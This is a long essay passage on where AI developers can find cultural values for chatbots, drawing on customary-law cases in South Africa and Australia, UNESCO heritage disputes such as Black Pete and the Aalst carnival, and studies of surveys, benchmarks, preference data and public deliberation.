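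The High Court defended the trial judge's use of the documents, finding that he hadn't assumed written evidence to be better than oral evidence. It also pointed out that the claimants had themselves relied on Curr and introduced the petition. This is a fair defence of how the trial was conducted, but it doesn't remove the imbalance between a settler who published his observations and people whose knowledge was passed on by word of mouth. Strelein (2003), in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria [2002] HCA 58* discusses the concern that such rules of proof discriminate between indigenous groups according to how "traditional" they seem. According to WikiEducator's *Native Title Settlements*, the state of Victoria still signed a cooperative agreement with the Yorta Yorta in 2004, covering public land, rivers and lakes.

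These courts had a legal reason to focus on the past, because they were deciding which rights had survived the arrival of a new sovereign, but AI developers have no such reason. If a Yorta Yorta family asks a chatbot for help with planning a funeral, a useful answer would reflect what Yorta Yorta families do now, even if they revived a custom after a long break. Yet a model can easily learn from Curr's books, while most of what the claimants know may never have been published.

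### In defence of written rules

Despite these problems, written rules have advantages, beginning with predictability. A man who knows who will inherit his house if he dies without a will can decide whether to make one. He and his partner can't plan if the answer depends on what his relatives agree after the funeral.

A written rule can also treat people alike. Two widows in neighbouring streets should not get different results because one has a kinder brother-in-law. Even the Natal Code had a respectable purpose here, which was to limit what one powerful official could do. But a clear rule can still sort people by race, as Section 23 did, so writing a rule down guarantees consistency at most.

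The most important advantage of writing customary law down is that it can protect weaker family members. Langa praised customary law for its flexibility and for family meetings that seek consensus. But what people actually do can be as unfair as an outdated code, because the people at such a meeting are not equally powerful. An eight-year-old girl is unlikely to win an argument with her grandfather, and the Law Reform Commission found that heirs often evicted widows or let them stay only on sufferance.

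South Africa's judges have sometimes chosen a firm rule for this reason. In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama*, a man had married a second wife, and the court had to decide whether Xitsonga custom required the first wife's permission. According to the Mail & Guardian, custom already included a flexible principle that he should get it, and six judges turned this into a strict requirement. The court was split over whether to do so. A strict requirement gives first wives more security, but it can invalidate a second wife's marriage, perhaps because her husband lacked a permission she didn't know he needed.

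Finally, people can challenge a rule more easily if they can read it. Ms Bhe's lawyers could challenge section 23 because its words were in the statute book. They would have struggled to bring a case against an unwritten habit among magistrates. The colonial codes went wrong mainly because a narrow group of men supplied the content and courts then treated later change as error. States can avoid both problems without giving up written rules.

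### What carries over to a model

AI developers face almost the same choice of informants as states did when they wrote down customary law. A developer who wants rules about inheritance will probably start with a ministry, a council of elders or a published code, because they are easy to find and give clear answers. The developer should also ask the people who would lose under the proposed rule, such as widows, younger sons and daughters. If they describe a different custom, the specification should include it too. Members of a community disagree often enough that the developer should be suspicious of a single confident answer.

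A written rule can also leave out the duties that came with the custom. If a user in Durban asks a chatbot who inherits under Zulu custom, "the eldest son" would fairly summarize the old official rule but omit his duty to support his mother and sisters. A training example with that short answer would teach the model only the part of the custom that magistrates used to enforce. It would be better for the written rule to include the duty, the period it covers, and the fact that South African courts no longer apply it.

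A developer could use the weighing in Shilubana to revise a value specification. When someone reports that a custom has changed, the developer would look for evidence of what people do now, find out who made the change, and then ask whether it harms anyone who can't easily object. Certainty matters less here than in court because few people make decisions about their property based on a chatbot's instructions, so a developer can update a rule on weaker evidence than a judge would need.

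Another difference is that the magistrate in Khayelitsha had the power to give the estate to the grandfather, whereas a chatbot can only tell a family that he is the heir. The difference shrinks if a government office uses the model to process claims, because an official with hundreds of files to get through may simply accept its answer.

The largest difference is that no court hears challenges to a model. Ms Bhe could identify the official who had made the decision and the law he had relied on, and judges independent of him could change the rule for everyone. A user who objects to a model's account of her customs can complain to the company that made the model, but the company then judges its own work. It could publish its rules and agree in advance to follow an outside panel's decisions. That would do part of what a court does, though the company could usually withdraw.

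Section 23 of the 1927 Act stood for 77 years before the Constitutional Court struck it down. A developer can correct a written instruction in an afternoon, but only after someone notices the mistake. Ms Bhe learned about the rule when a magistrate gave her home to someone else. A woman who hears from a chatbot that her partner's father inherits the house may believe it and move out, although that has not been the law in South Africa since 2004.

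## When communities dispute their own traditions

UNESCO measures customs against human rights, as the South African judges did when they rejected male primogeniture. Its 2003 Convention covers only heritage that is compatible with human rights and mutual respect, so a festival that humiliates a minority shouldn't be on a list, however old and popular it is.

A UN agency has good reason to keep practices that break UN treaties off its heritage lists. But this means that somebody has already edited the lists on moral grounds, and a reader can't see what is missing. A government that expects objections may decide not to nominate a practice, or may nominate it without the offending part, and the lists needn't record either decision.

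The editing removes some customs that no model should recommend, which a developer might welcome, but people also ask for advice about those customs. A list that leaves out a degrading ritual doesn't help a young woman whose family expects her to go through it.

The condition also doesn't specify who decides what is disrespectful when the people who celebrate a tradition disagree. The Dutch have argued about this for years.

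### The feast of Saint Nicholas

Dutch children receive presents from Saint Nicholas, or Sinterklaas, on the evening of 5 December. He arrives in mid-November with helpers called Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. People traditionally played them in black make-up and sixteenth-century Spanish costumes, often with a curly wig and red lips. *Acting in a National Play* (Wagenaar and Rodenberg, 2018) says Black Pete in his present form probably goes back to a children's book from 1850, and traces the first published protest to 1930. Sustained opposition began in the 1980s, after many people had moved to the Netherlands from Suriname, a former Dutch colony.

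Opponents see Black Pete as a racist caricature and a reminder of slavery. Jerry Afriyie, a leading campaigner, calls the character blackface, according to the German broadcaster DW. Marc Giling, who has played Black Pete, considers the accusation of racism misleading and a threat to an important Dutch tradition.

In a 2010 survey, Sinterklaas was the most popular tradition in the Netherlands, so it was an obvious candidate for the national inventory of intangible heritage. When the country joined the Convention in December 2012, its representatives presented the feast to UNESCO in Paris without Black Pete, because he was controversial. Anyone who learned about the feast from that presentation would not have learned about Black Pete, who was at the centre of the dispute.

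The Dutch heritage centre, which runs the inventory, needed a community to apply. It asked the Saint Nicholas Society, an umbrella organisation, and wanted the application to explain how the society would deal with Black Pete. Wagenaar and Rodenberg report that this request was one reason the society withdrew. A new organisation, the Sint & Pietengilde, which Giling helped found, applied instead. Stengs (2024), in *Van traditie naar immaterieel cultureel erfgoed*, writes that the guild wanted to secure Black Pete's place in the feast and described the black make-up as a tradition thousands of years old.

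The centre added the Sinterklaas feast, including Black Pete, to the inventory on 15 January 2015, after the culture ministry asked it three times to wait. DutchNews.nl's *Sinterklaas celebrations included in Dutch cultural heritage list* (2015) quotes the centre's director as saying that recognition involved no value judgement and that the community shows which traditions matter to it. The centre's magazine, *Immaterieel Erfgoed* (2015), admitted that not everyone was happy but called discussion part of intangible heritage.

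The centre therefore knew about the dispute, but only one side had applied. People who objected to Black Pete had little reason to seek recognition for him. Stengs, an anthropologist, argues that applications often come from people who feel that their tradition is in crisis. She also cites Kampen, where people use carbide to shoot the lids off milk churns. Many residents dislike the noise and the broken windows. Enthusiasts founded a guild in 2018 to get the custom recognised, and the inventory now includes it. A developer who reads such entries as the view of a whole town will mostly learn what the enthusiasts think.

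### The UN's view and the end of the entry

The plan to list the feast also made the dispute international. When Barryl Biekman, a Dutch politician, heard about the plan, she complained to the UN. In 2013, UN experts called for a national dialogue and reported that they had received threats and insults, according to UN News' *UN experts call for dialogue on controversy over Dutch 'Black Pete'*. Dutch defenders responded with a Facebook page that gained over two million likes in 48 hours. An article in NRC (2014) argued that the Convention now threatened the feast because officials demanded unnecessary protection plans.

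The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination wrote in 2015 that "even a deeply-rooted cultural tradition does not justify discriminatory practices and stereotypes". But it recommended "a different portrayal of Black Pete" rather than an end to the Sinterklaas feast, and it asked the Dutch government to prosecute attacks on protesters. Prime Minister Mark Rutte saw no need for the government to intervene in how Black Pete looked.

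Most of the change came from local organisers. In Amsterdam, the chairman of the parade committee reasoned that if Piet is black because he climbs down chimneys, as defenders often say, he needs only a few smudges of soot on his face. The city planned to change a quarter of its Piets each year and had changed them all by 2016. The children's television programme that many local organisers copy has used only soot-smudged Piets since 2019, as has the national parade.

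The centre removed the entry from the inventory in June 2022 because the feast no longer met the ethical principles of the Convention. De Jong (2022) quotes the centre's reasons in *Zwarte Piet en de Caraïbisering van het Nederlands cultureel Erfgoed*, an angry defence of Black Pete. The guild insisted that the figure had never been meant as racist, which the centre thought ignored how he hurts various groups. De Jong objects that the centre kept the review committee's members and report secret, and that the Dutch people had no say.

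The centre's principles made this a hard case. According to Kenniscentrum Immaterieel Erfgoed Nederland's summary, practitioners decide what their heritage is worth to them, but everyone involved must show mutual respect. The first principle helps little when some of the people who celebrate a feast find part of it insulting.

A developer who copied the inventory in 2021 would have found the feast listed as a recognised national tradition. By 2023 the entry was gone, although people still celebrated the feast. The centre explained the removal in a separate statement on its website, so a program that collects only the entries would miss the explanation.

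### What the polls measured

Surveys make the disagreement visible, but the results depend heavily on the question. Klapwijk (2021), in *Onderzoek Sinterklaas 2021*, reports on a yearly poll by the current affairs programme EenVandaag. Driessen and van der Schelde (2022), in *Nederland over (Zwarte) Piet*, did the same for the research firm I&O, and Hart van Nederland's *Kanteling in pietendebat* (2026) has the newest figures in this table:

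| Pollster | Position | Earlier support | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EenVandaag | Piet's appearance should not change | 89% (2013) | 56% (2021) |
| I&O | Piet should stay black, chosen from six statements | 65% (2016) | 33% (2022) |
| I&O | The tradition with Black Pete should stay as it is | 69% (2016) | 49% (2022) |
| Hart van Nederland | Full black make-up is better than soot smudges | 62% (2023) | 72% (2026) |

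In I&O's 2022 survey, support for Black Pete among the same 1,457 people was 33% on one question and 49% on another. On the first question, another 25% chose a mix of Piets that included black ones. Together these make 58%, close to what Hart van Nederland found a year later when it offered only two versions. Much of the apparent swing back to Black Pete therefore probably comes from the wording of the questions. The rise from 64% in 2025 to 72% in 2026 is more convincing because Hart van Nederland asks the same questions every year.

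National figures also obscure the views of the people most affected. In Klapwijk's survey, 32% of all participants wanted to change Piet's appearance, compared with 75% of the 525 participants of Surinamese or Antillean descent. This group is also divided. Of the 104 people of Surinamese or Antillean descent in I&O's sample, 25% wanted Piet to stay black, 17% wanted to abolish him, and 43% thought a small minority of opponents was spoiling the feast. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a single "Surinamese view".

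It is also unclear who the tradition's bearers are. Hart van Nederland found that 92% of people consider Sinterklaas a nice tradition but only 35% celebrate it. *Dutch humbug* (Comiteau, 2026) likewise reports that only a minority now take part, based on a survey by the bank ABN AMRO. Most people in a national poll are therefore giving an opinion on other people's celebrations. Separate figures for families with young children would be more useful.

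Black Petes have almost disappeared from official parades, although a November 2026 poll in Hart van Nederland's *Zwarte Piet nauwelijks meer te zien, maar naam blijft populair onder Nederlanders* (2026) found that only 36% support the changes to Piet. Vrij Nederland's *Zwarte Piet vecht zich terug met hulp van extreemrechts* (2026) reports that people dressed as Black Pete increasingly turn up anyway, including some well-known far-right figures. At the 2026 national arrival in the town of Grave, about thirty came by shuttle bus to hold their own parade.

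A model that followed majority preference would recommend black make-up, while one that followed official practice would recommend soot. Afriyie rejects majority preference as the standard. For him, the question is whether most Dutch people are tolerant enough to take account of those who experience discrimination, which better polling can't settle.

### A carnival that gave up its title

The carnival in Aalst, Belgium, is known for crude satire. UNESCO put it on its Representative List in 2010. In 2019, one float carried giant figures of Orthodox Jews with hooked noses, surrounded by money. One figure had a rat on his shoulder. Jewish organisations protested, as they had in 2013 when a group paraded in Nazi uniforms. In December 2019, UNESCO's Committee removed the carnival from the list because it had repeatedly included racist and antisemitic images, which violated the Convention's conditions.

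The mayor, Christoph D'Haese, denied that the town was antisemitic and argued that carnival participants mock everyone. Shortly before the Committee met, he announced that Aalst would give up the title. The 2020 parade again included caricatures of Jews.

The Committee withdrew only UNESCO's approval, and Aalst could keep its floats without it. The argument that satire needs freedom to offend has some merit, since a carnival would lose much of its character if a UN committee had to clear its jokes. But mocking every group does not affect every group in the same way. A float about the prime minister mocks one powerful person, while the 2019 float used images that antisemites have spread for generations about Jews as a people.

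The bearers in Aalst seem to have been fairly united, and most of the objections came from people outside the carnival, so the case is mainly about respect between communities. In a milder Belgian case, UNESCO withdrew recognition from the procession in Ath because of a blackface character called "The Savage". According to Travel Tomorrow, the mayor seemed somewhat relieved that the decision was out of the town's hands, and Ath could regain recognition if it dropped the character.

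A removal can be more informative to a developer than a listing, because the Committee has to explain what it found unacceptable. A dataset of only current entries omits these explanations.

### Who may ride on the floats

In Kyoto's Gion festival, neighbourhoods pull tall decorated floats through the city in a procession that UNESCO listed in 2009. Custom kept women off the floats, usually for reasons of ritual purity. Some neighbourhoods now let women ride as musicians, but others still refuse, including the one that runs Naginata-hoko, the lead float.

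Women may board some floats but not others, so a single rule for all of them would be wrong. A visitor who wants to join in has to ask the neighbourhood concerned.

The festival also shows that UNESCO applies the human rights condition unevenly. Japan is a party to the UN treaty on discrimination against women, which requires states to change customs based on fixed roles for the sexes. UNESCO nevertheless listed the procession, as it did the Gada system, which only men can join. Supporters can reply that separate roles aren't necessarily demeaning and that many rituals are only for women. That may be right, but it is a contested moral judgement, so a developer can't assume that a listed practice is fair to women.

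### Tradition as an argument

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", which is partly about what makes the tradition worth following. People in a university, for example, argue about what a university is for, and MacIntyre sees such arguments as a sign of a healthy tradition.

On MacIntyre's view, the dispute over Black Pete is as much a part of Sinterklaas as the presents are. Both sides often appeal to the same good, a happy feast for children, and disagree about which children it has to include. A description of Sinterklaas that leaves out the dispute is incomplete. MacIntyre's idea fits less well where people share no such aim. Someone who wants to abolish the feast, for example, is arguing from outside the tradition.

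Uma Narayan, an Indian-born feminist philosopher, is more suspicious of those who speak for a tradition. In "Essence of Culture and a Sense of History" (1998), she discusses sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Only some Hindu communities practised it, but colonial officials and Indian elites argued about it so much that it came to stand for Indian culture. Narayan also points out that leaders accept many new habits without complaint, then condemn changes in women's roles as a betrayal of the culture.

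The Dutch guild, the Sint en Pietengilde, made a similar distinction in an email to a local authority, writing that the feast evolves naturally but that this differs fundamentally from the changes a small group is now forcing on everyone. People can reasonably object to pressure, but organisers and teachers made many of the recent changes themselves, and the supposedly natural version owes a good deal to one schoolteacher's book.

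Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher, argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look like neat wholes mainly to outsiders. Participants know their culture through stories that they tell differently and argue over, while an observer who wants to understand or control the culture has a reason to simplify those stories. An AI developer who needs one rule per culture has the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) cites Benhabib among the critics of treating cultures as neat wholes.

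In *Who Are We?* (2022), Kwame Anthony Appiah explains why knowing someone's identity doesn't settle how to advise them. On his account, identities have labels, and people dispute whom a label fits. An identity also gives people reasons to act, such as "because I am a Jain, I should avoid harming this animal". Appiah calls these reasons "norms of identification", and members dispute them too. Most Jains think their religion requires a vegetarian diet, but they disagree about milk. A label also affects how others treat a person, often through stereotypes.

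Suppose a user mentions that she is a Jain and asks for a dessert recipe. A model with the rule "Jains are vegetarian" might suggest a milk pudding. A model with the stricter rule that Jains avoid dairy would refuse to suggest one, even to a Jain who has eaten it all her life. Either model would do better to ask whether she eats dairy.

None of these philosophers thinks that disagreement makes every position equally good. The heritage professionals who wanted models to report the dispute over Erlitou could hope that new excavations would settle it. Evidence can also correct the claim that black make-up is thousands of years old. But evidence can't settle how much weight to give a minority hurt by a tradition against a majority fond of it, so a developer who takes a position on that has to give moral reasons.

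### When pointing out dissent does harm

Some people would object that outsiders who draw attention to dissent weaken communities already under pressure, because a small people negotiating with a government needs to appear united. If a chatbot stresses that the P'urhépecha disagree about UNESCO's listing of their song, a ministry can use the division to ignore those who want the listing removed. Chinese officials did something similar when they suppressed "unhealthy" Uyghur gatherings.

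The harm would be worse if models treated minorities differently from majorities. A chatbot might describe a Christmas dinner without mentioning people who object to Christmas, yet add a paragraph of criticism to every answer about an indigenous ceremony. Researchers could test for this by asking about fifty majority customs and fifty minority customs, then counting how many answers of each kind mention critics.

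Silence about a dispute usually helps whoever already speaks for the group. Narayan has written about Indian feminists whose opponents dismiss them as Westernised, although their criticism comes from their own lives. A model that left out such critics to protect the community would be shielding its leaders from criticism by other members.

Dutch defenders of Black Pete also complain about outsiders. Stengs describes how a group in Staphorst violently stopped demonstrators in 2022, and says that many people there wanted no outside interference. The complaint is much weaker in this case because the state wasn't threatening the villagers' language or land, and the demonstrators were protesting about a feast in their own country.

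A developer can reduce the danger by relying on criticism that members have chosen to publish, and by leaving out names or details that could expose them to punishment. The model also needn't raise a dispute that is irrelevant to the question. If a child asks what Sinterklaas puts in shoes, for example, it can answer without mentioning the UN.

### What should Piet look like?

A teacher new to Utrecht who is organising her primary school's Sinterklaas party might ask a chatbot what the Piets should look like.

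A chatbot that treated the 2015 inventory entry as its standard would tell a user that Black Pete is recognised Dutch heritage and explain how to do the make-up. If she followed the advice, she might learn about the dispute from an upset parent. After 2022, the inventory would give the chatbot no entry to follow, so its answer would depend on whatever else it had learned.

A better answer might be: "I'd suggest a few smudges of soot, which official parades and children's television now use. Many Dutch people still prefer full black make-up, but others, including many Black Dutch people, find it racist. You could ask what the school did last year, and tell parents early if you plan a change."

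This answer reports the dispute and still gives advice. To justify the advice, the developer needs to know what each side can accept, which differs from what it prefers. Klapwijk's 2021 survey asked which Piets people would accept at their local parade:

| Version of Piet | All participants | Surinamese or Antillean descent |
|---|---|---|
| Full black make-up | 71% | No majority |
| Soot smudges | 59% | 76% |
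| Other colours | 36% | 66% |
| No make-up | 25% | 60% |

Soot smudges were the only version that a majority in both columns accepted. In 2026, Hart van Nederland found that 64% of its respondents still accepted them, though most preferred full black make-up. A poll that asked only about preferences would not have shown this compromise.

The developer also needs to know what official bodies have decided about schools. In 2014, the Dutch human rights institute rejected a mother's complaint against a primary school in Utrecht but said the school would have to change Black Pete's stereotypical features in future. After several people complained about discrimination, the Ombudsman for Children (2016) concluded that the character "requires adaptation". These decisions are especially important because children can't easily stay away from a school party.

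All of this information needs a date and a place. In the 2026 poll, 52% of people in Amsterdam preferred soot smudges, but 92% in Limburg preferred full black make-up. If the teacher took a job in Limburg, the chatbot could still recommend soot for a school party, but it should warn her that many parents will probably object.

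## Do other sources of cultural values do better?

The advice for the teacher in Utrecht came largely from opinion polls, which, unlike the heritage inventory, showed what people could accept. Developers can also use questions from ordinary people, large collections of preferences, public deliberation, or registers that communities run. The same six questions about authority, norms, coverage, currency, dissent and correction apply to all of these sources as to an official list.

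### Opinion surveys as targets

A survey organisation puts fixed questions to a sample of the population. A developer can give a model a short description of each respondent and train it to answer as that person did. Surveys reach people who practise no tradition on a heritage list, and they report disagreement as percentages.

Much of that disagreement disappears inside the model. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this with the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Each model read about 60 words on a real respondent, including age, religion and how traditional the person's outlook was, and then answered a question as that person. There were 10,000 such cases. Ziaei then compared how widely the answers varied:

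spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A score of 1 means the simulated people differ as much as the real ones, and 0 means they all agree. The most accurate model, which Ziaei trained on survey answers, scored 0.50. It scored 0.87 for Great Britain but only 0.11 for Nigeria, where its simulated citizens gave almost identical answers.

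Survey training caused only part of this loss. An ordinary pretrained model scored 1.22, so its answers varied too much. The first stage of chatbot training cut that to 0.59, and a later stage raised it to 0.64. Survey training then lowered it to 0.50. Some loss is unavoidable, because a 60-word description doesn't fully determine a person's views. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with only these descriptions would score about 0.31 on average, and Nigeria's score is well below even that.

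Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar flattening between countries. They trained six small models on survey answers from up to 14 countries. On their scale, people's answers differed between countries by 37.9 points. The models' answers differed between countries by more than 17 points before training and by less than 11 afterwards. When asked how often they attended religious services, the trained models tended to pick the answer that 39% of people had given.

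Both studies had models impersonate respondents. A developer who only wants a chatbot to report that opinion is divided could avoid much of the problem by giving it the published percentages to quote.

Even if a model copied the survey perfectly, the developer would still face the harder problem of deciding which opinions a chatbot should act on, which can't be settled with survey data. In one question, respondents rate whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. Ziaei's best model answered 1 for every respondent in every country, while the Kenyan average was 3.44. The model simulated Kenyan respondents poorly, but 1 is still the right answer for a chatbot to give a Kenyan husband.

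Survey questions are also rather abstract. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning them into concrete dilemmas, for example by replacing a question about the importance of religion with a decision about workplace policy. Direct survey answers predicted the choices on most topics, but not all, so a developer who infers behavior from a survey will sometimes be wrong.

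### What people put first

Fixed questions limit what people can bring up. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) instead asked people an open question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important. The answers came from nine countries in a larger survey of 5,629 people. A language model sorted the answers into eleven categories, such as food, customs and religious rituals, and the researchers checked a sample of 258.

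They then had three models, all now old, describe each country's culture 425 times and sorted the descriptions the same way. This gave two sets of percentages per country, one for what people mentioned and one for what appeared in the models' descriptions.

On average, 45% of the labels for people's answers were for architecture and physical spaces, 14% for customs and 7% for food. Values, norms, beliefs and morality together made up just under 7%, ranging from 2% in Mexico to 12% in Brazil. The models' answers covered the categories much more evenly, as an encyclopedia would. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend.

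The question begins with artifacts, which invites people to name objects, so the low figure for values doesn't mean that people care little about them. The labels can also hide what an answer means. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, and the answer counted as architecture. Both are holy sites at the centre of long disputes between Hindus and Muslims, so the respondent may have had more in mind than buildings.

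MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also report that the three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, which they see as a sign of shared bias in the training data. Part of this correlation comes from how the errors are calculated. Each error is the model's percentage minus the human one, so the same human figures, with their huge peak for architecture, go into all three sets of errors. Any models whose percentages were spread evenly would appear to make nearly the same mistakes.

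The method is still useful, and it could test a heritage list in three steps:

1. Sort a country's entries into the same eleven categories.
2. Calculate the share of entries in each category.
3. Compare these shares with the shares in people's answers.

Intangible heritage lists exclude buildings by design, so a fair test would drop architecture from the human answers and recalculate the other shares. In Brazil, customs would rise from 18% to 27%, and values from 12% to 17%. If only a few of Brazil's entries dealt with values, the list would be a poor guide to what Brazilians put first.

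A good match would show only that the list covers the right topics. The match might also be partly circular, since people may name a festival because schools and tourist boards have promoted it as official heritage.

### Questions from ordinary people

Researchers can also ask people what a model ought to know, rather than what they themselves value. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had people write questions from their own experience with help from an AI tool. One example is that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. A visitor who moves the tissues breaks a real rule, but a heritage list is unlikely to include it.

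Five other people from the same country or region then answered each question, and Chiu and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This reduced more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions. Many of the rejected questions were probably bad, but the rule also removes good questions on which people from the same place disagree.

Suppose 60% of a community holds one view and 40% another, and each of the five picks one answer. The chance that at least four agree is about 42%, so most such questions are dropped. In about a fifth of those that remain, the four or five who agree hold the minority view, and the test marks it as correct. A developer using the finished test couldn't tell these questions from the ones on which everybody agrees.

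Chiu and colleagues did let people mark several answers as correct. The models they tested, which are now dated, averaged 21% on questions with several accepted answers and 50% on the others.

### Denmark's crowd and Denmark's canon

Two Danish tests allow a direct comparison. *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was built from ordinary people's questions, and Daisy was built from the official canon. For *DaKultur*, 63 people prompted small language models and accepted or rejected the answers, which produced 1,038 usable exchanges in two months.

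Participants accepted 42% of the answers from a model trained on native Danish text, but only 14% and 15% from two similar models whose Danish training consisted of translated instructions. They mostly rejected answers because the facts were wrong or incomplete, and rarely because the Danish was bad. The native text helped more with lifestyle and norms than with trivia, so models can evidently learn some unwritten knowledge from ordinary writing.

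As well as the prompts about cafés, mushrooms and families, Nielsen and colleagues, who built Daisy, object to "Do you know Faser?", which seems to refer to niche pop culture, and to a request for a day out in Copenhagen. They argue that such a collection mixes factual, practical, stereotypical and cultural knowledge. They also ask whether a culturally competent model should generalise about Danes at all, or recognise that Danes differ.

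DaKultur came out before Daisy and so doesn't respond to it, but its design suggests a response. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treat culture as shared beliefs, norms and worldviews, and their topics include work, education and everyday life. By that definition, picking mushrooms is a suitable subject. Five other Danish speakers also checked whether each prompt depended on a Danish context, and about 94% did. As for generalising, a person who asks what Danish families are like can reject a stereotype and accept an answer that says they vary, which a quiz with one short answer doesn't allow.

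The reply is most convincing about conduct. One DaKultur prompt is about what to do with an unmarried 25-year-old, whom Danes traditionally cover in cinnamon, and another is about how to request a raise. The canon's 108 works of art don't deal with either. Daisy's questions are easier to check, though, and its topics don't depend on who happened to see an advertisement.

DaKultur recruited mainly through universities and reached hardly anyone under 20 or over 70. Participants avoided political and moral subjects, even though they were anonymous and nobody had told them to, so their contributions leave out much of what a value specification needs. A useful next step would be to show prompts from both collections to a random sample of Danes and ask which ones a chatbot in Denmark must get right.

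Three of Daisy's four authors later co-wrote *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which suggests starting points for the rules of a Danish model. These are professional ethics, Danish and European law, and a 2016 "survey of 300,000 Danes" that put the welfare state, freedom and trust at the top. The paper does not include the 2006 canon among them.

This seems to be the vote for the Danmarkskanon, a second official canon, which the culture ministry compiled that year. It lists values instead of artworks. People voted online from a shortlist, so the result had more public input than the canon of artworks, but the vote wasn't a representative survey. The vote also shows that a government can ask the public about values directly, without relying on heritage.

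### Choosing between answers

Developers often train chatbots on preference data. People see several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the model learns to produce answers like it. Nobody has to state the underlying norm, which makes the method easy for participants but the resulting values hard to inspect.

Community Alignment is a large dataset of this kind from Meta, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data can show disagreement instead of one person's taste.

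The typical weakness of preference data is that people can choose only among the answers they are shown. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort from their faith. If all four answers are secular, they have to pick a secular one, and the model learns that people like secular comfort.

Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, offering them answers selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of the people. The models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and a set of four ordinary answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

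Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. Models trained with ordinary answers beat their original versions on a chosen value about as often as chance would predict, while those trained with the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so they show that a model can learn such preferences, but not that people would be happier with it.

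Even the better method left out traditional answers in 40% of cases. A developer could have community members write some of the answers, which is slower but doesn't depend on what a model generates.

### Deliberating on the rules

Public deliberation comes closest to producing a value specification, because people discuss how the model itself should behave. It suits Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a written "constitution" of principles.

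In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's. This was an encouraging start, but because the participants all came from one country, the experiment provides little evidence about cultural differences between countries.

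For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted more widely, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

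The 80% figure depends partly on how the reasoning model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They also ranked answers without discussing them with each other. OpenAI then decided internally which changes to adopt and didn't check the final wording with the participants.

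One way to include more people is to let AI agents deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 people who had to divide a budget for AI safety. Most preferred to take part themselves, although that meant a discussion with four AI agents rather than other people. Participants rated having agents deliberate for them above the simplest alternative, in which a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that alternative and taking part directly.

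In a related simulation by Anthis and colleagues, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The study didn't cover cultural questions, but the same effect would matter there. A community that values restraint in discussion might lose influence because its agents followed that norm.

Beltoft and colleagues have the best idea for handling dissent. Their constitution would mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested rule would have a main version and at least one minority version, all with equal standing and a note of who proposed them. For a rule to count as contested, the disagreement must survive informed discussion, be shared by a group, not just held by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The Dutch dispute over Black Pete would probably meet all three conditions.

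They have tested the process only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. It withstood attempts to push through harmful rules until more than 55% of the citizens were malicious. But half of the committee members were developers, whom they assumed to be honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, almost every rule in the typical run was harmful. The result is therefore reassuring mainly to people who already trust the developers.

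Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still undecided at the end. Deliberation takes time, and the organiser usually decides what people discuss first and what happens to their conclusions.

### Registers that communities run

The first argument for community authority is that people who practise a tradition know things about it that a ministry doesn't, such as what parents on Shimo-Koshikijima want Toshidon to tell their children. Practitioners are also the first to notice when a tradition changes, and they suffer most if a chatbot gets it wrong.

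Another argument for asking communities directly is based on rights. If a tradition belongs to a community, outsiders need a good reason to decide what it means. UNESCO accepts this in its ethical principles. It says each community should assess its own heritage, which "should not be subject to external judgements of value or worth". A developer who follows this principle would ask the community before turning its customs into rules, and would let it refuse.

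Finland shows that a national register can start from the communities. Since 2016, the Finnish Heritage Agency has run a wiki where communities write and edit entries about their own living heritage, so they can correct a mistake without waiting for a committee. The United Kingdom, which joined the 2003 Convention in 2024, has also invited communities to submit traditions for its inventory. Finland's education ministry still chooses which wiki entries join the official national inventory, and the British government sets the criteria for submissions.

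The CARE principles go further. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 for data about Indigenous peoples. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the second principle, a people should govern how others use its data, even if the data are easy to copy, rather than only be consulted about someone else's dataset.

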